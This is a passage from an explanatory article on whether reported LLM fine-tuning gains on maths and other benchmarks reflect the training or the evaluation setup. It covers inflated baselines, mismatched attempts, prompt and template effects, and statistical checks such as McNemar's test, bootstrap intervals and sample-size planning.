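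They acknowledge part of this problem. Some of their better baselines use worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models had none. But they argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat an improvement available without training. They also ask researchers to publish their trained weights and the individual answers behind each score so that others could settle the matter.

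The gain reported for Oat-Zero-7B, which Liu and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and whose weights are public, fell by about half when Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the evaluation. Liu and colleagues reported an average of 51.4 percent on five maths benchmarks, against 26.5 percent for the baseline with the Qwen-Math template, a gain of 24.9 points. In the rerun, the trained model averaged 50.4 percent on the corresponding benchmarks and the baseline 37.5 percent, a gain of 12.9 points. The new setup raised the baseline by 11 points, which accounts for most of the drop. Liu and colleagues had found almost the same gain, 13.2 points, when they gave the baseline no template.

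The smaller Oat-Zero model shows the same pattern. Its average changed by one point, while its baseline's changed by almost five. A better evaluation setup evidently doesn't raise every model's score equally. This makes the corrections by Chandak and colleagues more believable for other models trained from the same baselines, though it doesn't establish the exact size of any correction.

A model also has no single correct score before fine-tuning. Published MATH500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B include 49.4 percent from Shao and colleagues, 51.0 from Wang and colleagues, 51.8 and 54.2 from two tables in the paper by Yang and colleagues, and 64.3 from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Using the lowest of these as the baseline instead of the highest would add about 15 points to a reported gain.

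### How the criticised papers responded

The later version of *Spurious Rewards* kept its headline gains. The abstract listed for ICML 2026 reports gains of 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones, and does not indicate a higher baseline.

The later version adds an explanation of how random rewards could change a model. GRPO, the training method, limits how far one round of updates can push a token's probability from its old value. If the limit is 20 percent in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.90 can fall only to 0.72, but the upper limit of 1.08 never applies because no probability exceeds 1. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, and the limit blocks only some of the downward pushes, so the token tends to become more probable. Shao and colleagues argue that this bias strengthens behaviors the model already had.

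One such habit in Qwen models is solving maths problems by writing program code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent during training with spurious rewards, and that accuracy rose with it. If the extra code caused the higher accuracy, part of the gain comes from a real change in how the model works, not from a faulty baseline. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, which have different habits. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the surprising results as dependent on how well a model already suits the task.

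A follow-up post from the same project, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports the critics. It reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 percent over Qwen's default prompt. If that means percentage points, changing the prompt raised the score nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

Wang and colleagues concede that fixing the answer format may account for most of the improvement from some training questions, and for a large part of the improvement from the full training set. They maintain that some questions do more than that, including one about the speed of the wind on a sail. The sail question is an odd example. Its answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the training data gives 12.8. The untrained model already answered 12.7 in 57.8 percent of 128 attempts, so the question can't have taught it much new mathematics.

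Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for using the right format. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 74.9 percent with this reward and 82.7 percent with the confidence reward. The comparison is matched, and the difference of 39 questions suggests that confidence training did more than fix the format.

The GSM8K result is less convincing. The same model scored 28.0 percent with the format reward and 64.5 percent with the confidence reward, but a model that solves three quarters of the competition problems in MATH500 should solve far more than 28 percent of grade-school problems. The format training on GSM8K probably failed. If so, the comparison can't rule out format as the source of the gain from the confidence reward.

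### Many models under one standard setup

Before rerunning published models, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much a score moves when only one condition changes. They tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using the evaluation program lighteval and the runtime vLLM. Most of the variation they found was on AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems).

- **Random seed.** In 20 runs with different seeds, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23.
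- **Temperature and top-p.** Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average score by up to 15 points. Changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores.
- **Hardware.** On five computing clusters, the AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.
- **Evaluation program.** DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6 percent on AIME'24 in both lighteval and evalchemy. s1.1-7B scored 22.2 percent in one and 17.7 in the other.
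- **Prompt.** Models generally did best with a maths-specific instruction inside their own chat template. Instruction-tuned models lost the most without a template.

Some of these differences are mostly chance. The comparison of evaluation programs used three seeds, or 90 answers per score, so the 4.5-point gap for s1.1-7B is a difference of four answers. The hardware differences are harder to attribute to chance. If each score is an average over ten seeds, as in most of these experiments, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about four points between five clusters.

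The paper reports a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds. However, the standard deviation for independent answers to 30 questions can't exceed 9.1 points, so the higher figures are probably ranges. In the paper's main results, the standard deviation on AIME'24 is mostly between 3 and 8 points, which is still enough for a single run to create or hide an ordinary fine-tuning gain.

For those main results, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model on the same type of processor, chose suitable decoding settings for each, and averaged scores over ten seeds on the AIME and AMC problems and over three on the other benchmarks. The table shows how many points selected trained models scored above or below their baselines.

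| Baseline and trained model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B → Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B → STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B → FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 | +4.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B → DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → SimpleRL-Zoo | +2.0 | +2.0 | +12.6 | +10.3 |
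| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → LIMR | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → Oat-Zero | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 | +14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → OpenThinker | +18.2 | +18.7 | +11.2 | +16.9 |

The Open-RS models, whose developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, lost the largest share of their gain. Under the standard setup, Open-RS3 is slightly ahead of its baseline on two of the four benchmarks and slightly behind on the other two, and none of these differences is distinguishable from noise. Among the reinforcement-learning models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues found a robust gain only for DeepScaleR.

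Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math produced much larger gains, and these remained when the baseline was rerun. On MATH500, the three 7-billion-parameter models in the table lead their baseline by 12 to 15 points, or at least 60 questions. This baseline had received no instruction tuning, so it had more room to improve at answering questions. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9 percent, above all three.

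Those gains almost disappear on AIME'25, a competition held after Qwen2.5 came out. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to older benchmarks. Memorised questions may also contribute. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80 percent of each question's text and asked it to continue. It reached the correct answer on 58 percent of MATH500 questions but on none from AIME'25. If a model has seen a question before, training may only make it better at recalling the solution, and comparing the model before and after training under identical settings won't reveal that.

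Supervised training on worked solutions from stronger models held up best. OpenThinker gained as much on AIME'25 as on AIME'24.

### When the two models get different numbers of attempts

Like a low baseline, giving the trained model more attempts than the baseline can inflate a gain. Suppose two identical models each solve a problem in 30 percent of attempts. The expected score is 30 percent with one attempt, but 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, with five attempts and credit for any success. Giving one model five attempts and the other only one would therefore produce a 53-point gain without any training. According to Tu and colleagues, papers often report many-attempt scores for the trained model while giving the baseline only one attempt or a few.

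Avg@64 is the average accuracy over 64 separate attempts. It has the same expected value as the accuracy of a single attempt but is less noisy, so comparing it with a one-attempt baseline doesn't favour the trained model. Comparing pass@64 with that baseline usually does, because pass@64 needs only one of the 64 attempts to succeed.

Tu and colleagues reran seven trained models, averaging the scores over 32 attempts per problem. The original papers' scores were higher than the reruns in eight of 14 results and lower in six. But on AIME'24 alone, six of the seven original scores were higher, by up to 15.8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues also reran three of these models, and their baseline, R1-Distill-1.5B, scored 28.7 percent.

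| AIME'24 accuracy | Original paper | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

The two sets of reruns agree to within about three points, less than the value of one problem, and the original scores are all higher. In these cases the trained model's score was too high, whereas in the seven papers that Chandak and colleagues criticised, the baseline was too low. Open-RS3 gains 1.0 point when both models are evaluated under the same conditions, but subtracting the rerun baseline from its original score would give a gain of 18.0 points.

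Choosing between checkpoints also gives the trained model extra chances to score well. Wang and colleagues saved their model every 20 training steps, for up to 2,000 steps, and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the six test benchmarks, while the untrained model had only one version. Picking the best of up to 100 checkpoints will favour those that scored well by chance, especially on small benchmarks, but this can't plausibly explain a 20-point lead on MATH500.

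A model that refuses less often also makes more attempts, which can raise its total score. Tu and colleagues compared related models on factual questions and counted how many each left unanswered. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct skipped 1,136, while R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, skipped 102. On questions that both answered, the instruct model was right 12.5 percent of the time and the reasoning model 10.5 percent. But any correct answers among the reasoning model's roughly 1,000 extra attempts add to its total. It could therefore score higher than the instruct model if refusals count as errors, but lower if a wrong answer is penalized more than a refusal.

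Fewer refusals can coincide with better answers, as they did in DeepSeek's much larger models. The reasoning model R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, and its accuracy on the shared questions was 34.6 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for V3.

### How much of a gain is format?

Yang and colleagues tested how little training could produce a large maths gain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over ten worked solutions, and varied the solutions' content.

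| Ten training examples | MATH500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| Correct step-by-step solutions | 81.2% | 64.0% |
| Step-by-step solutions with wrong answers | 79.2% | 62.6% |
| Steps in the wrong order | 69.8% | 52.4% |
| Solutions to other problems | 48.4% | 46.7% |
| Final answers only | 16.8% | 8.3% |

Ten examples can't cover much mathematics, and it made little difference whether their answers were correct. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different sets of correct examples, and MATH500 accuracy averaged 81.0 percent with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the result didn't depend on a lucky choice of examples. They conclude that the model mainly learned the format.

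"Format" here covers both where to put the answer and how to write out a solution step by step. Writing out the steps helps a model reach the right answer as well as present it. The models trained on final answers alone did far worse than the baseline, probably because they had stopped working through the problems. The experiment therefore shows that the gain needs very little new knowledge, but not how much of it comes from better presentation and how much from better use of existing knowledge.

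The size of the gain on the College Math benchmark is uncertain because the paper appears to report two scores for the same untrained model, 21.6 percent in its main table and 37.5 percent in a later one. The trained model scored 47.9 percent, so the gain is either 26.3 or 10.4 points.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and models fine-tuned from it the same brief training before testing them. Each model trained on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's other questions, where it was rewarded for matching its own most common answer. In published scores, measured without this training, the fine-tuned models averaged 27.1 points above the baseline. Nearly all of that lead disappeared once every model had the training. One exception was DeepSeek's R1-Distill model, which had learned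 from a much stronger model and stayed ahead.

To check whether training on the test questions invalidated the scores, Wang and Heckel trained the models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, where they did almost equally well.

A stronger objection is that the preparation is itself reinforcement learning, so the "baseline" is another trained model. Practice on one question and rewards for majority answers are both methods from the papers that Chandak and colleagues criticised. The baseline's similar score shows that a recipe using few resources can match several that use more, but not that any of them taught only familiarity with the task. The 27.1-point lead also compared scores across papers, since Wang and Heckel took the baseline's score from one paper and most of the trained models' scores from others.

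Training a model to show its work, finish its answer and put the result where software can find it helps people who never adjust the prompt. They get little use from ability that the baseline doesn't show by default. Prompting isn't always an easy substitute for this training. When Yang and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt instead of training on ten, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 51.8 to 48.0 percent on MATH500 and from 57.7 to 28.1 percent on GSM8K.

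This is a good defence of the claim that the trained model is more useful as delivered, but a poor one of the claim that training improved reasoning, particularly when removing a template or adding a meaningless prompt gives much of the same improvement. It also applies only to formats that users need. Few people outside benchmarks need a number after "####", and a user whose software expects a different format may not benefit at all.

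### Reversals in matched comparisons

Most of the dramatic changes above come from crossed comparisons, in which one of the two scores was measured under worse or luckier conditions. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran both models under their standard setup, large gains disappeared, but the few reinforcement-learning models in the table that scored below their baselines did so by less than one point.

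Three studies measured a before-and-after improvement under more than one precision or runtime, and none found a clear reversal when both scores came from the same setup. In the Tetun medical test, the change was negative only when the before and after scores came from different setups. Zhang and colleagues' improvement from worked examples almost vanished in Ollama but stayed positive. Wu, Lin and Yao came closest to a reversal. After their adapters were merged and requantized, two of their three models scored 0.7 and 1.1 points below their 4-bit baselines on GSM8K, or about 9 and 14 of its 1,319 questions. Those two models certainly lost their gains, but their drop below the baseline may be noise.

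Changes to the prompt or the output limit have produced clearer reversals. Training Llama-2-7B-chat in Alpaca format raised its GSM8K score, but the gain became a loss when the prompt was plain text. With 1,319 questions and three training runs, that change is too large to attribute to chance. On Yang's 542 programming problems, two reasoning models scored above their baseline with an output limit of 8,000 tokens but significantly below it with a limit of 2,000.

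## How can an evaluator tell whether a gain comes from the model or the setup?

An evaluator can investigate a surprising gain or loss with five checks, starting with those that need the least compute. Reading the saved outputs needs no new computation, and comparing the prompts takes minutes. Comparing log-probabilities takes a few forward passes. Scoring both models under both setups takes up to four benchmark runs, and tracing a fault to one setting can take many more.

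### Count the failed answers

For each model under each setup, the evaluator counts empty answers, answers cut off by the output limit, answers from which the scorer extracted nothing, and requests the server rejected, as Ollama did with some tool requests.

An evaluator needs to count the answers that hit the token limit separately for each model and task. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) had five models reason about reading-comprehension questions in six languages, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Overall, 3.6 percent of answers hit the limit, but the rate was 20 percent for GPT-OSS-20B in Amharic and zero for DeepSeek-V3.1 in every language.

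If the scorer marks failed answers wrong, the percentage of answers that failed limits how much of a gain they can account for. Suppose a fine-tuned model leads its baseline by 8 points, and 12 percent of the baseline's answers failed but none of the fine-tuned model's did. The failures could account for the whole gain. If only 1 percent of the baseline's answers had failed, they could account for at most one point.

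Counting doesn't catch answers that the scorer misread, such as when it takes the 95 in "Confidence: 95%" as the answer, so the evaluator should also read a few dozen ordinary answers from each model, both right and wrong. Answer length is another clue. Pape and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model's GPQA answers were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in Transformers. Reading can't reveal why a complete, fluent answer is wrong, and it doesn't help with multiple-choice scores based on probabilities, because there is no text to read.

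### Compare the token sequences

The evaluator records the exact token IDs that each setup sends to the model for a few questions and finds the first position where they differ. Comparing the text isn't enough, because a log may leave out special tokens, and two tokenizers can split the same text differently. The sample should include every kind of prompt in the benchmark, such as those with a system message, worked examples or tools. If a server doesn't return token IDs, it may still report the prompt's length in tokens. A prompt that is one token too long could have a second beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token.

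This check finds wrong templates, missing system messages and missing markers for the assistant's turn. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, provide some evidence that such faults can matter more than arithmetic faults. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on medical questions with two independently written training programs, one of which used a generic chat layout instead of Qwen's template. Correcting the layout changed the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens in held-out text) by 0.15, while correcting two arithmetic faults changed it by 0.0003.

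The template fault raised the loss by 5.8 percent while every training measurement looked normal. Comparing token sequences revealed the fault, but testing individual operations did not. Tran and Dang used their development records to reconstruct which check found which fault, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the checks. The evidence also comes from training one small model, not from benchmark scores.

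Identical token sequences rule out differences in the prompt, but not a mistake that both setups share. They also don't rule out problems that arise after the model receives the prompt.

### Compare log-probabilities on the same tokens

To avoid comparing answers that have already diverged, the evaluator can take a prompt and a fixed answer, such as a saved response, and feed the same tokens through both setups. Each setup returns the log-probability of every answer token, given the tokens before it. For an answer of m tokens, the typical difference is

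R = √[(1/m) Σ (log p_laptop − log p_server)²],

where the sum runs over the answer tokens. If one setup gives a token a probability of 0.60 and the other gives it 0.54, the log-probabilities differ by about 0.1.

Pape and colleagues calculated a similar measure for the part of each answer that two runtimes had in common. Most runtimes stayed within 0.01 of Transformers, although the differences were larger for the reasoning models. A quantized model will differ more from its 16-bit version, so no single threshold suits every comparison. The evaluator can get a reference value by running one trusted setup with two batch sizes.

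The check is most useful when the evaluator runs it on both models. If switching to the laptop changes the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities far more than the baseline's, the adapter, the merge or the second quantization may be at fault. If the two models have identical log-probabilities on the laptop, the runtime probably never loaded the adapter, or rounding erased it. Tran and Dang's evaluation had this kind of fault. It ran without the adapter, so the loss stayed at the untrained model's value at every checkpoint, which looked like failed training.

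Log-probabilities on fixed tokens usually don't show the effects of sampling settings, repetition penalties, length limits or extraction rules. They also can't be used to predict the score, since even a tiny difference can change the output when two candidates are nearly tied.

### Score both models under both setups

An evaluator has to compare scores to find out how much a difference between setups affects the gain. In this invented example, a baseline and a fine-tuned model each answer the same 1,000 questions on both a server and a laptop. The table groups the questions by which of the four answers were right. The last column shows the gain on the laptop minus the gain on the server, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

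| Questions | Baseline, server | Fine-tuned, server | Baseline, laptop | Fine-tuned, laptop | Change in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 0 |
| 305 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| 40 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| 25 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| 70 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | −1 |
| 60 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| 20 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | −1 |
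| 30 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | +1 |
| 20 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | +1 |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | +1 |
| **Total right** | **565** | **620** | **535** | **500** | |

Moving to the laptop costs the baseline 3 points and the fine-tuned model 12. The four scores give two matched gains, two crossed gains and the interaction:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95 percent interval |
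|---|---|---|
| Matched gain on the server | +5.5 | +3.2 to +7.8 |
| Matched gain on the laptop | −3.5 | −6.2 to −0.8 |
| Crossed: fine-tuned on laptop, baseline on server | −6.5 | −9.0 to −4.0 |
| Crossed: fine-tuned on server, baseline on laptop | +8.5 | +6.0 to +11.0 |
| Interaction (laptop gain minus server gain) | −9.0 | −11.8 to −6.2 |

**McNemar's test** checks whether a matched gain could be due to chance. Like the exact coin-toss test applied earlier to the Tetun scores, it uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the server, the baseline alone answered b = 45 questions correctly, and the fine-tuned model alone answered c = 100. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the test statistic as (b − c)²/(b + c). The result is 55²/145 = 20.9, which exceeds the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual 5 percent level.

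That threshold is an approximation and becomes unreliable for small counts. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the common rule of using the exact test when b + c is below 25.

**The standard error** of the gain gives its likely size of error. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference between the models. The squares of these contributions add up to b + c, and subtracting the part due to their average leaves the spread:

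standard error = √[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n]/n.

On the server, the standard error is √(145 − 55²/1,000)/1,000 = 0.0119, or 1.19 points, and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The formula fails when the models hardly disagree. Haj Ahmed and colleagues use it for their fine-tuning gains, and when two versions of a model had the same result on all 100 questions, it gave an interval from zero to zero, even though the two versions could still differ on other questions.

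**The bootstrap** gives intervals for all five differences. The evaluator draws 1,000 questions with replacement from the original 1,000, keeping each question's four results together, and calculates the five differences. The evaluator repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and takes the middle 95 percent of the values for each difference as its interval. With this many questions, the intervals should be close to those in the table, which come from the standard-error formula.

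The four results for each question have to stay together because a hard question tends to be hard for both models in both setups. Drawing separate questions for the two gains would treat the gains as independent and raise the interaction's standard error from 1.42 to 1.83 points.

When a benchmark contains groups of related questions, the evaluator has to draw whole groups. For example, the 2,500 questions in the multilingual maths benchmark MGSM are 250 problems in ten languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 points. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such paired and grouped comparisons.

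### Why compare the two gains directly?

In the invented example, both matched gains are significant and have opposite signs. This doesn't settle the matter, because each significance test compares one gain with zero and neither measures how far apart the gains are.

When the gains come from the same questions and both 95 percent intervals exclude zero in opposite directions, the interaction must also be significant. The gains then differ by more than 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors, and the standard error of the difference can't exceed that sum. The evaluator still needs to test the interaction directly to estimate its size, which here is between 6.2 and 11.8 points. The direct test also lets the evaluator set a stricter threshold if this was the most striking of many comparisons.

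Testing the difference between two gains directly can change the conclusion when only one of them is significant. Suppose the gain is +2.5 points on the server and −0.5 on the laptop, each with a standard error of 1.2. Only the first is significant, so the gain seems to disappear on the laptop. But if the errors are independent, the difference of 3.0 points has a standard error of 1.7, so it is not significant at the 5% level and could be due to chance.

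Abbas and colleagues tested this directly by comparing the effects of quantization on each question under cloze and lettered scoring. The effects differed significantly between the two methods in 13 of the 64 comparisons.

The four-score test doesn't identify the cause of an interaction or show which setup is right. An interaction near zero also doesn't rule out a fault that affects both setups, such as an error in the answer key.

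### Change one setting at a time

To find the cause of a discrepancy between two setups, the evaluator starts with the one that gives the unexpected result and changes one setting at a time to its value in the other. A good order is the prompt, the output limit and decoding settings, the precision, and then the runtime. When a change removes the discrepancy, the evaluator should make the reverse change in the other setup. If that setting is the cause, the unexpected result should appear there too.

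With many settings, it can be faster to change half of them together and then split whichever half contains the fault. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since five settings with two values each have 32 combinations and need 64 benchmark runs for two models.

The evaluator can start by rerunning only the questions whose results changed, which takes little compute. In the invented example, the fine-tuned model lost 130 correct answers on the laptop and gained 10. If a new template restores most of the 130, the old template is a likely cause of the loss, but the evaluator still has to run all 1,000 questions because the new template may break other answers. With sampling, some of the 130 would recover on any rerun, even with the old template, because the evaluator selected them for having gone wrong.

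This method works best when one setting causes the whole problem. If two settings interact, their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect, as with Ollama's extra BOS token and repetition penalty. Some changes also can't be separated. Moving from Transformers to Ollama usually means converting the weights as well as changing the runtime, so Masoudian and colleagues treat the conversion as part of Ollama's effect.

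### How many questions does a 2-point gain need?

When the net change is small, the standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n, where b + c is the number of questions on which the two runs disagree. If they disagree on 27 percent of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, b + c is about 356 and the standard error is 1.4 points. If they disagree on 20 percent of GPQA's 198 questions, b + c is about 40 and the standard error is 3.2 points. The 95 percent intervals extend 2.8 and 6.2 points either way, so a measured 2-point gain on either benchmark would not establish that the true change is positive.

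Here, two runs disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. The 27 percent that Pape and colleagues found for the DeepSeek model in Ollama counts all differing answers, including any where both are wrong, so it is only an upper limit for b + c.

To plan a test, an evaluator chooses the smallest gain worth detecting, δ, and estimates the share of questions, d, on which the models will disagree. The required number of questions is about

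n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of δ. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, derives an equivalent formula. Without the 0.84, it gives the number at which a measured gain of exactly δ becomes significant. A true gain of that size would then be detected only about half the time. For a 2-point gain, the results are:

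| Disagreement between the models | Questions for a measured 2-point gain to be significant | Questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 480 | 970 |
| 10% | 960 | 1,950 |
| 20% | 1,920 | 3,920 |
| 27% | 2,590 | 5,290 |

If the models disagree on 10 to 20 percent of questions, a benchmark therefore needs roughly 2,000 to 4,000 independent questions to detect a 2-point gain. GSM8K is large enough only if they disagree on less than about 7 percent. GPQA is too small however often they disagree, because a 2-point gain is only four questions. Even if the models differed only on those four, and all four favoured the fine-tuned model, the exact test would give a p-value of 0.125.

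A larger gain can be weaker evidence of a real difference if there are more questions that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. In the study by Haj Ahmed and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 6 points in Amharic, with six questions improving and none getting worse, and the interval was +1.3 to +10.7 points. Qwen3-4B gained 7 points in Maltese, but 14 questions improved and seven got worse, so the interval was −1.9 to +15.9, which includes zero. The rate of disagreement between runs in that study ranged from 0 to 55 percent, so an evaluator should measure it in a small trial run before choosing a benchmark.

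*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that a gain can be statistically significant even if it is smaller than the smallest gain the test can reliably detect. The test will miss these smaller gains more often.

Standard sample-size calculators can also mislead. In Kotawala's example, comparing two models with 65 and 60 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.3 between their results requires 1,028 questions. Three of the five tools and formulas tested led to an answer of 515 when the user applied a common shortcut for paired data. The tools correctly reported the number for one of two separate groups, but the shortcut didn't allow for that.

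Gains of half a point are difficult to confirm even on large benchmarks. Kotawala found a difference of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions. The approximate version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, which fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. A large benchmark can also make a trivial setup effect statistically significant. Gemma-3-1B's scores moved by 0.2 points on average in LangChain, but Masoudian and colleagues found significant differences on two of 11 measures.

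### What repeated runs can and can't show

Test questions, sampling, training runs and the setup can each change a measured gain, and each needs a different kind of repetition.

Another equally suitable set of test questions would give a different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. If each model always gives the same answers, rerunning the benchmark would produce 50 and 52 every time, but the difference of two questions still isn't reliable evidence that the second model is better. An evaluator can estimate this uncertainty from the variation across questions, using the paired standard error or the bootstrap.

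With one answer per question, the paired standard error already includes the variation from random sampling. Averaging several answers per question reduces this variation, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that using ten answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

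Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores more stable. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which averaging repeated answers can't remove.

**Training runs.** Fine-tuning the same model with a different random seed produces different weights. Adding test questions makes the score for one trained model more precise, but measuring how reliable the training method is requires more training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a range of 7.7 points between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) also reports surprisingly large variation in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning procedure.

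A faulty setup can shift every run in the same direction. If a runtime lowers a model's score by 10 points, averaging 12 runs reduces the random variation but leaves the 10-point error. For example, Pape and colleagues measured the DeepSeek model's loss on GSM8K in Ollama with 12 seeds and got the same low score each time. Someone who had only the Ollama results might have taken that score for an exact measurement.

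An evaluator can check the noise estimate by scoring one model twice in the same setup and comparing the runs as if they came from different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. If the analysis often finds significant differences between identical models, it is underestimating the noise. The test can't detect a setup error, though, because both runs share it.

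To reveal a systematic runtime error, the evaluator has to change the runtime, preferably to one that shares little code with the first. Ollama builds on llama.cpp, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between Ollama and Transformers. Similarly, Tran and Dang count the programs in six languages from their training experiment as a single test of the arithmetic, because all six used the same underlying code for it.

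## Should both models run under identical settings, and what should be reported?

Running both models under identical settings shows what training changed under that one setup. To find out what each model can do, an evaluator has to choose the best settings for each separately. A company about to release a model mainly wants to know what its users will get, so it should test the setup they will use.

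These designs can give very different answers for the same pair of models. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues scored Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K before and after training it in Alpaca format. Their results give four gains, depending on the design:

| Design | Baseline | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical settings, Alpaca text | 9.10% | 33.99% | +24.89 |
| Identical settings, plain text | 15.31% | 6.06% | −9.25 |
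| Best format for each model | 20.62% | 33.99% | +13.37 |
| Deployment in an application that uses Llama chat format | 20.32% | 21.31% | +0.99 |

The third row may slightly overstate both models' scores because the formats were chosen for their scores on the test questions themselves. All four gains are correct for their own setups, but a developer who advertised the 25-point gain would disappoint anyone who used the model in Llama chat format.

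### How each design can mislead

Identical settings can suit one model but not the other. They often favour the fine-tuned model, because developers tend to test in the format they used for training. For comparisons under a standard protocol, Tang and Zheng recommend fixing the serving interface and treating it as part of the measuring instrument. But in their results, no single tool format was best for every model.

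Evaluators also have to decide whether "identical" means the same values, such as a temperature of 0.7 for both models, or the same rule, such as using each model's own chat template.

**Choosing settings separately** for each model can hide unequal tuning effort. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good settings for the fine-tuned model but only one for the baseline, and chance moves each score independently by about 1.5 points. The best of the 20 scores will be about 2.8 points too high on average, so the fine-tuned model will tend to look better even if fine-tuning didn't help. This inflation is usually smaller in practice because scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together.

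Choosing the settings on separate questions removes this bias, but the model whose settings were searched more thoroughly may still end up with better ones. Equal effort means running the same number of trials for both models, over a range that includes settings likely to suit the baseline. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a search that always used the template would have missed almost 12 points. Pape and colleagues warn that choosing the runtime after seeing the results could also raise a score, and recommend fixing it beforehand. They found no evidence that earlier papers had exploited this.

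**The deployment setup** combines the effects of training with those of compression, templates and server software, and the result may change with the next software update. Even a crossed comparison can be legitimate here. If a hospital runs the 16-bit Tetun baseline on a server and is considering the fine-tuned 4-bit model for its laptops, the measured difference of −1.30 points is the relevant one.

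The strongest evidence for a claim about a training method is a gain that remains when each model runs with its own best settings, because the gain then can't be due to a poor prompt for the baseline. This design takes the most work, so a reasonable minimum is to score both models in two formats, one suited to each model, with all other settings identical. If the gain differs between the formats, the developer should report both results.

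### Greedy decoding or sampling?

Masoudian and colleagues recommend greedy decoding for any comparison between runtimes because it removes sampling noise. In their experiments, sampling could obscure the runtime's effect even when they averaged five answers per question. Pape and colleagues also used greedy decoding, but they note that it isn't the best choice for every model and can cause repetition in some reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B.

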